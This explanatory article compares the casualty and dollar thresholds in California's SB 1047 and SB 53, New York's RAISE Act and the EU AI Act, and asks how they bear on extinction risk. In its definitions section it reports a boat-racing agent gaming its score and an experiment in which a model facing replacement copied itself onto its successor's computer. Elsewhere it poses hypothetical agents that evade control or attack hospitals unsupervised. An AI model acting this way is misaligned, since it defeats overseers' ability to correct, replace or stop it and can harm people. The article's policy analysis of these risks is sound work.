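# Mass-casualty thresholds in frontier AI laws and the risk of human extinction

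## What are these laws, and what is a harm threshold?

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Four measures matter most here: California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024; its successor, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53); New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act); and the European Union's AI Act. All four address large-scale harm, and the American ones set numerical thresholds for it. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers have to plan for harm that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

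Many of the people who pressed for such laws fear human extinction. In 2023 several hundred AI researchers and executives signed a statement that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". California legislators had that sentence in a bill analysis the day before the Assembly voted on SB 53. The analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists loss of control over AI among the signatories' concerns. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, signed the statement, and Anthropic later supported the bill. About eight billion people are alive today, so extinction would exceed the statute's figure of 50 casualties by a factor of roughly 160 million. This gap raises the questions of why people who fear extinction would back such a law, and whether the law does anything about extinction.

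Fear of extinction cannot fully explain SB 53, since labor and civil society groups also backed it. But there is still a gap between extinction and the law's casualty threshold, and judging that gap requires distinguishing a few terms that people often confuse.

### Extinction, misalignment and loss of control

Extinction risk is the risk that all humans die. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an example, whether or not an AI system helped design it.

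Existential risk is the wider term, covering both extinction and any event that leaves people alive but permanently destroys humanity's prospects. For example, a world dictatorship might use automated surveillance so effectively that no later generation could overthrow it. That would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died in the takeover, so a law with a casualty threshold might not cover it.

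Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The committee's analysis describes a well-known case from Amodei's earlier work, in which he was developing a system that taught itself to play a boat-racing video game. The system's goal was to score points, and it discovered that it could score more by driving in circles inside a harbor, hitting other boats and catching fire while the power-ups there replenished, than by winning the race. The scoring rule had failed to capture what Amodei wanted. The committee worried that the same kind of mismatch could be catastrophic once AI systems hold critical roles in society, though this is an extrapolation from the boat example.

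Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The clearest example would be a model that copied itself onto computers its developer could not reach and kept running there after the developer tried to shut it down. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an experiment by Meinke and colleagues that showed a limited version of this. In the experiment, a model scheduled for replacement inserted its own code into the computer intended for the new version. The researchers had set up the situation to see what the model would do, so nobody lost control of it. In September 2025, the committee also acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the danger from rogue or deceptive AI, partly because there was still little evidence.

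Misalignment and loss of control are conditions of an AI system, and extinction is an outcome they need not lead to. The boat was misaligned, but anyone could have switched it off. Extinction doesn't require either condition, since a perfectly obedient model could help a malicious person make the virus. Many of those who fear extinction worry about the two conditions combined in a very capable system, one that has the wrong aims and that nobody can stop.

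### Scope thresholds and harm thresholds

A scope threshold is the amount of computing power, cost or revenue that determines which models and companies a law covers. A harm threshold is the number of casualties or dollar amount of damage that determines which harms the law applies to. Both are large round numbers, sometimes in dollars, which may be why accounts of these laws so often confuse them.

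SB 53 covers a "frontier model", which the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to reach 10^26. The figure is a running total, not a speed, and it includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust a finished model) that the developer applies. The committee's analysis mistakenly describes the same figure in SB 1047 as operations "per second".

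Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If the developer and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has considerably more duties. The law applies to frontier developers regardless of revenue, so a start-up with no income that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would still have to publish a basic report when it released the model and tell the state about certain dangerous incidents. A company with no frontier model has no duties under the law, however high its revenue.

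New York now uses the same two figures for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Earlier drafts included a cost threshold. SB 1047 would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and the RAISE Act originally used the same two thresholds, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The imaginary machine would perform that many in about four months. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold belongs to its most strictly regulated class, models with "systemic risk". It sets no revenue or casualty threshold for that class.

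The harm threshold, with its figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion, determines which dangers a developer must address in its report. A company can check today whether it meets a scope threshold by counting its computing and reading its accounts, but it cannot check the harm threshold this way because that describes an event that has not happened. A developer above the computing threshold must produce the report even if its model has never injured anyone.

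No amount of harm can bring a developer into scope. If a model trained with a fiftieth of the computing helped someone to kill a thousand people, its developer would have had no duties under SB 53. In the findings at the head of the statute, California's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. They evidently expected the scope figures to go out of date, since the statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, every year from 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. That review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the harm threshold.

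Some published summaries describe these laws inaccurately. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* defines New York's large frontier developers by revenue alone, omitting the computing test. CalMatters, a California news site, reported that SB 53 "only targets" companies with $500 million in annual revenue, which overlooks the duties of smaller frontier developers. The same article applies the 50-death threshold to cyberattacks but counts any harm from a chemical or biological weapon, whatever the toll. SB 53's definition requires a risk to involve both a listed kind of incident and harm above the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead presents the casualty figure and the kinds of incident as alternatives, so a model that escaped its developer's control but harmed nobody would meet the definition.

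The first version of the RAISE Act made such mistakes easy for a hurried reader, because its scope and harm thresholds both included the number 100 and a dollar amount. As TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* correctly explained, it covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing (scope) and aimed to prevent events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage (harm).

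### What the laws ask of developers

SB 53, like the final RAISE Act, works through disclosure. It does not ban any model outright or set a technical standard that a model has to pass. Both laws rely mainly on three tools.

A safety plan, which both American statutes call a frontier AI framework, is a published explanation of how a large frontier developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A public report, or transparency report, accompanies each new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large developer's report also summarizes the results of its risk assessments. A developer files an incident report to notify the state of any of a short list of dangerous events, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

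The EU AI Act has its own versions of the safety plan and the incident report, with different names and different triggers.

### Where the laws stand in December 2026

| Law | History | Status | Scope threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Legislature passed it in August 2024; governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Never became law | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost |
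| SB 53 (California) | Governor signed it on 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In application since August 2025 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Over 10^25 operations for the "systemic risk" class |

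State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of what became SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 aimed to put their June 2025 report into law. It passed 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

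New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would then amend it. The amendments brought it much closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. Commentary on the RAISE Act from 2025 therefore probably describes a different law, with a different scope and harm threshold.

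New York's start date has not changed. On 10 November 2026, the state opened the portal where large developers must register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits. A Utah bill also used the 10^26 figure and cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

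That opposition is the main uncertainty about the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules can override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. EPIC disputes that the administration can override state law without Congress.

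Congress could override these state laws. The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, adopts the 10^26 threshold and would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate nearly the same areas. One of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since described a version in which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. It is unclear which version will prevail, or whether either will pass. There was still no comprehensive federal law on AI when Keith (2026) reported on the dispute on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

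## How do the California and New York laws define the harm they target?

Each definition has five parts: how large the harm is, how it comes about, how closely the model or its developer must be connected with it, how many incidents may produce it, and what the legislators excluded. A harm must satisfy all five. Most summaries give only the size. Even legislative staff did this in the September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which shortened the SB 53 test to "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage" and left out serious injuries, which count equally with deaths.

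*NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrongly treats the casualty figure in the first RAISE Act as one of several alternatives. The Future of Privacy Forum made the same mistake with SB 53. The IAPP article also counts helping someone commit a foreseeable crime as a critical harm, but in the bill, foreseeability appears in a clause that limits a developer's responsibility for harm caused by someone else.

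### SB 1047: four critical harms and no casualty number

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that Governor Newsom vetoed, used the term "critical harm" for four kinds of harm that a covered model had caused or "materially enabled":

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- A model carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for one, and the attack or series of attacks causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.
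- A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person had committed it.
- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs that is of comparable severity.

The weapons provision would have required casualties, regardless of the financial damage. It would not have covered a radiological bomb, built with a model's help, that contaminated a port and closed it for a year but killed nobody. The state would have had to argue that this harm was comparable in severity to the other harms listed.

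No later version of these laws has such a catch-all. It would have helped cover dangers that legislators didn't foresee, and AI may well produce some. But it would also have left developers guessing what they had to prevent, especially because the main standard of comparison, "mass casualties", was undefined. The bill's definitions section gives figures for other things, such as the network speed of a computing cluster, but doesn't specify how many casualties are "mass" or whether the injured count.

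Earlier drafts used the term "hazardous capability", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized as a model's capability to enable certain harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to such a model. Those drafts counted casualties only for harms involving weapons. Cyberattacks and autonomous crimes had to cause $500 million in damage, so a cyberattack that stopped a city's ambulances and killed 300 people but did little property damage could have qualified only through the catch-all provision.

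The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the bill's definition of harm in June 2024. It replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm", added mass casualties to the provisions on cyberattacks and autonomous crime, and removed the "significantly more difficult" test. The committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains the changes with the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not have covered because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife.

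According to the bill's author and sponsors, the test was meant for information that people could easily find elsewhere. A model that repeats such information adds little danger, but the test makes much less sense for things a model does itself. The committee therefore replaced it with an exemption for harms that came from publicly accessible information, which it called "imperfect" in its analysis. One worry was that the information online might have come from another advanced AI. By August, legislators had partly addressed this by requiring that an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from a source other than a covered model.

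The final text of SB 1047 kept two more exclusions. It excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause that harm. It also excluded harm unless the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it.

### SB 53: what makes a risk "catastrophic"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) replaced the term "critical harm", which refers to an event, with "catastrophic risk", which refers to the possibility of one. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will contribute to a large harm. The statute doesn't specify how probable the harm must be for the risk to count as foreseeable or material, so a developer that puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten thousand has to decide for itself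 whether that is material.

#### Size

The harm has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The most natural reading is that deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough. The statute does not define "serious injury".

Property may be tangible or intangible, which presumably covers stolen cryptocurrency as well as burned buildings. A fall in a company's share value does not count. If it did, a fall of just over 1 percent in the shares of a $100 billion company would exceed the threshold.

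#### Causal link

The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model has to "materially contribute" to the harm, but the model need not be the only cause, or even the main one. Because the definition includes "storage", it could cover harm done with a stolen model. If thieves took a dangerous model from a developer's poorly protected computers and used it to make a nerve agent that killed people, the developer's storage of the model could have contributed to the deaths even though the developer never released it.

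A test of contributing to harm is probably easier to meet than SB 1047's "caused or materially enabled". A person can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway, but enabling a harm usually means making it possible.

#### One incident

All the harm must come from a single incident. The July 2025 draft was broader, covering a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

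Suppose an unsupervised agent defrauds a million people of $2,000 each over a year, for a total of $2 billion. Under the July draft this would clearly have counted as one scheme, but a developer could argue that the enacted law treats it as a million small incidents. That argument might fail, because the statute does not define "incident". The harm from a single incident can still be spread over time. If someone released an engineered virus on one day and people died of it over the next two years, those deaths would all seem to arise from one incident.

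#### Expert-level help with weapons

The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things. The first is giving someone expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A person can direct the attack from start to finish, and usually would. Help with conventional explosives is not on the list, even if the bomb would kill hundreds.

The term "expert-level" reflects the advice of the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. The group recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that these models add to the existing danger from older technology such as search engines. In the committee's example, a search engine can lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can put that information together and guide the person through making a new one.

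#### Unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes

A frontier model can also meet the test when it acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and its conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

SB 53 covers cyberattacks on any target, while SB 1047 required the target to be critical infrastructure. SB 53 is narrower in another respect. Its July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whether or not a human supervised it. The enacted version covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it seems to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a criminal gang directs the model step by step, even if thousands died.

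SB 53's list of crimes is also shorter. The July draft included any "serious or violent felony" committed with limited human intervention, and SB 1047 included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence. Under SB 53, an accident could kill far more people than the threshold requires and still not count as a catastrophic risk. If an agent running a chemical plant on its own misjudged a valve, it might release gas that killed 200 people, four times as many as the threshold requires. A person who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter but probably not of murder, and manslaughter is not on SB 53's list. If the agent was following its instructions, it had not escaped anyone's control either.

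Murder and theft depend on what the offender intended, but it is unclear what it means for a model to intend something. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 avoided this problem with a test of whether the conduct would be a felony if a human undertook it "with the requisite mental state". SB 53 has no such phrase, so a court would have to decide which human mental states, if any, to assume when judging the model's actions.

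#### Evading control

The remaining possibility is that a model evades the control of its developer or its user. The text does not require a crime or a harmful purpose on the model's part. A model that evaded its developer but still obeyed its user would qualify. This provision comes closest to the loss of control that many people who fear extinction have in mind.

A model's escape alone is not enough, because the harm threshold applies here too. But a developer whose model escaped without hurting anyone might conclude that the next escape could be much worse.

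The committee justified all of these provisions by saying that each describes a capability that would previously have required expert-level knowledge. This explains the provisions on weapons and cyberattacks well, but it fits evasion poorly, because no expert could make a machine evade control before capable AI systems existed.

#### Exclusions

SB 53 excludes four things:

- risk from information that a model outputs, if the information is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model;
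- risk from lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it;
- loss of equity value, which does not count as damage to property.

The scope of the exclusion for public information depends on what "substantially similar form" means. The facts needed to make a pathogen might be scattered over twenty scientific papers. If a model collects them, corrects the mistakes and writes out a procedure, that procedure was not public even though each fact was. Given the committee's remarks about pathogens, the exclusion probably does not cover such a procedure. A developer also cannot rely on the exclusion because a competitor's chatbot gives the same information, since that is a foundation model too. It is less clear whether a web page written by a chatbot counts as a separate source.

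The federal exclusion means that a developer need not plan for, say, the casualties of a lawful military cyber operation that uses its model. Neither SB 1047 nor the first RAISE Act had this exclusion. The committee's analysis lists it, along with the exclusions for public information and equity, among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The exclusion for other software seems intended to keep developers from being blamed for harm just because their models were used. If a hacker's own program did all the damage and the hacker used a frontier model only to organize the program's log files, the exclusion should protect the model's developer.

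SB 53 contains this definition twice. The second version, in the bill's whistleblower protections, replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". Employees who assess or manage these risks are therefore protected when they raise concerns about any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including ones below the computing threshold.

### New York's two definitions

The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a critical harm as one that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or that did $1 billion or more in damage to money or property rights. The developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm.

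The harm could come about in two ways. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was conduct by a model, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had committed it. Cyberattacks were not listed separately, but most serious ones would presumably have been crimes of the second kind. The harm did not have to come from a single incident.

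The first RAISE Act required developers to test whether a model could evade control, as something that might increase the risk of critical harm. But the act did not list evading control among the ways a model could cause that harm, so a model that escaped and then killed people would have counted only if its conduct amounted to a crime.

The New York text also had a provision, which California's lacks, that attributed harm inflicted by another person to a developer only if three conditions were met. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the harm had to be one that better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced. If a terrorist had got past every reasonable safeguard to obtain a model's help with a nerve agent,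 the deaths would not have counted as the developer's critical harm. The provision mattered because the bill also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Little of this survived. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. According to MultiState, she and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to replace much of it. Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) on 6 January 2026. It passed its second chamber on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

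New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to the law firms Morrison Foerster (*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*) and Cooley (*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The New York State Senate's text of the amendment also has a separate section on loss of equity. Cooley describes the general categories of model conduct as unchanged from the June 2025 version, but that version did not include evading control.

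New York widened the definition by roughly halving the number of victims required and adding evasion of control, but narrowed it by confining the harm to a single incident and covering fewer crimes. This makes it hard to call the new definition simply weaker or stronger.

### The versions side by side

| Version | Size of harm | How it comes about | Causal link | Incidents | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
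| SB 1047, before the June 2024 amendments | Mass casualties for weapons; at least $500 million for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous crime; threats of comparable severity | Harm "significantly more difficult" to cause without such a model | One or several related | None separate from the causal test |
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | Mass casualties, with no number; or at least $500 million, except for weapons | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crime with limited oversight; harms of comparable severity | Model caused or materially enabled it | No limit | Public information; other software, without material contribution; harm unconnected with the developer's actions |
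| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | Weapons; crime without meaningful human intervention | Developer's use, storage or release caused or materially enabled it | No limit | Harm by another person, unless foreseeable and preventable |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Weapons; conducting or assisting cyberattacks; serious crime with limited human intervention; evading control | Developer's activities materially contribute | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Legislators had not yet added those for public information, federal activity and equity |
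| SB 53 as enacted in September 2025, and the RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Expert-level help with weapons; cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Developer's activities materially contribute | One | Public information; lawful federal activity; other software, without material contribution; loss of equity |

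### An attack on a hospital network

An invented case shows how the parts work together. A company leaves an AI agent, built on a frontier model, running unsupervised overnight. The agent breaks into a hospital network to use its computers and, in the process, shuts down patient monitors and drug records. Forty patients die, nobody else is seriously hurt, and property damage totals $20 million.

This case meets most of the SB 53 test. The agent carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and one attack on one network counts as a single incident. The developer surely contributed materially to the harm by deploying the model, and none of the exclusions applies. But the harm is too small to meet either threshold. It affected 40 people, and the law requires more than 50, while the $20 million in damage is far below $1 billion.

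If the same attack killed 60 patients, the harm would be large enough with no other change to the case. Eleven serious injuries on top of the 40 deaths would probably also be enough, since that makes 51 people. A summary that mentions only deaths can therefore mislead readers about which attacks qualify.

A developer writing its safety plan does not know the death toll in advance, however. It has to ask whether an attack that kills or injures more than 50 people is foreseeable, and an attack that has already killed 40 is good evidence that it is. The smaller attack would therefore be hard to leave out of the next safety plan. (It might also be reportable on other grounds, because the list of reportable incidents uses partly different tests.)

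Other changes to the story matter more than the number of deaths. Suppose a human hacker had approved each of the agent's steps. The attack would probably fall outside SB 53 whether it killed 60 people or 600, because a human meaningfully oversaw the agent and the agent had not evaded anyone's control. SB 1047 would very likely have covered it, as would the July draft of SB 53 if more than 100 people had died. Or suppose the agent attacked two unrelated hospitals a month apart and killed 30 people in each. The total would still be 60, but a developer could reasonably argue that these were two incidents, each below the threshold.

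The older definitions would have treated the original case differently. A hospital network probably counts as critical infrastructure under SB 1047, which included systems whose loss would be debilitating to public health in California, but the bill leaves unclear whether an attack that kills 40 or 60 people causes "mass casualties". Both attacks would have been too small to qualify under the first RAISE Act and the July draft of SB 53. New York's amended law should produce the same results as California's enacted law.

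### Nobody seems to have explained the numbers

There appears to be no public explanation for the choice of 50, 100, $500 million or $1 billion. SB 53's opening findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not how many victims make a catastrophe. In July 2025 the committee wrote that the high threshold "creates a regime in which only the most dire situations are captured". That is a reason for a high threshold, but it would support a threshold of 1,000 people as well as one of 100.

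Legislators cut the figure from 100 to 50 between the bill's versions of 8 July and 5 September 2025. The corresponding passage of the September analysis leaves out the remark about dire situations and gives no reason for the new number. The analysis lists more than a dozen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to meet objections, but the list doesn't include the lower casualty figure, which widens the bill. Supporters may have won the lower figure in return for the concessions, but this is a guess.

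It is equally unclear why the threshold rose from $500 million to $1 billion. SB 1047 would have raised its figure with inflation every year from 2026, but SB 53 has no such adjustment. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, $1 billion would be worth half as much after about 23 years, so the law would cover smaller losses than it does today.

The exact casualty figure probably matters less than the attention it gets suggests. Nobody can forecast the death toll of an engineered virus or an autonomous cyberattack to within a factor of two, so a developer that had to plan for harm to 100 people would mostly have to plan for harm to 50 as well. But the laws exclude human-directed cyberattacks and fatal accidents caused by AI agents following instructions, however many victims there are.

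## How does EU law define systemic risk without a casualty number?

The EU AI Act's test is whether a risk is "systemic", with no casualty figure or closed list of incidents. Legislators added the term late in the negotiations, after the release of ChatGPT. The term is older in finance, where it means the breakdown of a whole system rather than one part, as when a bank's failure brings down the banks that lent to it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act widens the idea considerably, because many of the dangers it covers come from a model's effects on society.

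Systemic risk is different from "high risk", another term in the Act. The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk based on its intended use, for instance in education or credit scoring, but it classifies a model as having systemic risk mainly based on what the model can do, even before anyone knows which products will use it. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares the high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and the model to a powerful jet engine that could be used in many different machines.

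### Article 3(65), phrase by phrase

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk in a single sentence. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces that sentence next to its own list of risks.

The risk has to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. So a danger seems not to count if a much weaker model poses it just as much. For example, spam alone is presumably not a systemic risk, whatever the volume, because a small, old model can write it.

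Carey calls this definition recursive because it measures advanced models against the most advanced models. Read literally, the definition raises the bar with every new release, so a model could no longer count as having high-impact capabilities once a competitor overtook it, even though it was unchanged and just as dangerous as before.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The rule covers pandemics and cyberattacks, but its reference to the market fits the first stated purpose of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which is to improve the functioning of the EU's internal market. The impact can come from the models' reach (how widely people and businesses use them) or from negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". The definition doesn't specify how large an impact has to be to count as significant.

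The negative effects can be on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Health, safety and security cover roughly the same harms as the American laws, such as an epidemic, an explosion at a chemical plant or a terrorist attack. Fundamental rights are much broader and include privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination. If recruitment software across Europe relied on a model that rejected qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, the effects could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt. "Society as a whole" seems to cover harms that are hard to trace to individual victims, such as a collapse of trust in elections.

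Finally, the impact must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain is the series of companies between a model's developer and its users. If a model had a flaw that let outsiders extract confidential data, the same flaw could appear at the same time in a bank's chatbot, a hospital's records system and a tax office's help desk built on it. "At scale" is the closest the definition comes to a measure of size, and it has no number either.

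The value-chain requirement fits some of the worst dangers poorly. If a terrorist used a chatbot once to make a pathogen, the disease would spread from person to person, not from company to company, so a strict reader could argue that nothing had propagated across the value chain. The Code avoids this perverse result by explicitly naming biological attacks as a systemic risk.

### Which models are in the class

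The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online text that includes the July 2026 amendments, classifies a model as having systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

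A provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market, can contest this presumption. Its arguments must be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission must reject arguments that are "not sufficiently substantiated".

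The computing figure is only a proxy for capability. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it one of the relevant approximations, and adds that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. Carey objects that a model below the threshold could still pose a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure.

The Act addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate individual models. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists criteria that include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size or quality of the training data, and the computation, cost, time or energy used in training. Other criteria concern the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its users, and one benchmark is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Carey complains that the Act doesn't explain how to weigh these criteria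 against one another.

If a company trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the threshold, and 40,000 European businesses let it run their computers unattended, the Commission could still decide to classify it as a systemic-risk model. SB 53 doesn't seem to give any official a comparable power over a single model.

The name of the class is a little misleading, because a model can enter it for being capable or widely used, without anyone having identified a particular danger. The provider's duty to look for dangers begins once the model is in the class.

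### The outcomes legislators feared

The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives examples of the systemic risks legislators had in mind. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. A recital explains the reasons for an EU law and helps courts interpret it, but imposes no duties of its own.

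The recital then lists dangers that "international approaches" had already identified, including weapons, cyberattacks, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves and models that train other models. The same paragraph therefore covers both biased content and self-replicating AI, which could do vastly different amounts of harm. SB 53 is meant to cover only the most severe harms in that range.

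The largest event in Recital 110 is a chain reaction that might affect an entire city, community or field of activity. A city has far more than 50 people but far fewer than all of humanity. However, the recital introduces its examples of systemic risk with "include, but are not limited to", so they do not limit what counts as systemic risk.

### Four risks in the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code turns this general language into a list. Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but not Meta, and reports that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

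Signatories always have to consider four "specified" systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: a model enables an attack or an accident, for example by making a weapon much easier to build or much more destructive.
- Loss of control: in the Code's words, "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Cyber offense: a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
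- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

Samwald and colleagues list misalignment with human intent or values as a possible cause of loss of control, along with deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

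The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk in itself, even if nobody dies, and the provider then estimates how probable and how severe the resulting harm would be. Under SB 53, a model's evasion of control is a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to harm above the casualty or dollar threshold, although the law sets a lower threshold for the incidents that developers must report. Under the Code, a developer whose model had escaped a test environment without hurting anyone would find it hard to leave the escape out of its assessment.

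The cyber category is also broader than California's because it includes attacks that a criminal gang directs step by step, which SB 53 seems to exclude.

The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in Article 3(65), Recital 110 or the Code's list of risks. These texts do mention loss of control, which worries many people who fear extinction.

### How a provider finds other risks

Besides the four specified risks, the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice requires a signatory to compile its own list of further risks, starting from the areas in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company must consider past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

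The Code's examples of possible systemic risks include major accidents, concentration of power, and harm to public mental health, privacy, economic security and non-human welfare. For each risk, the company considers how fast the harm could arise, whether it could set off other harms, and whether anyone could reverse it. It also considers possible sources of the risk, including the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools it can use. It then decides which risks are systemic.

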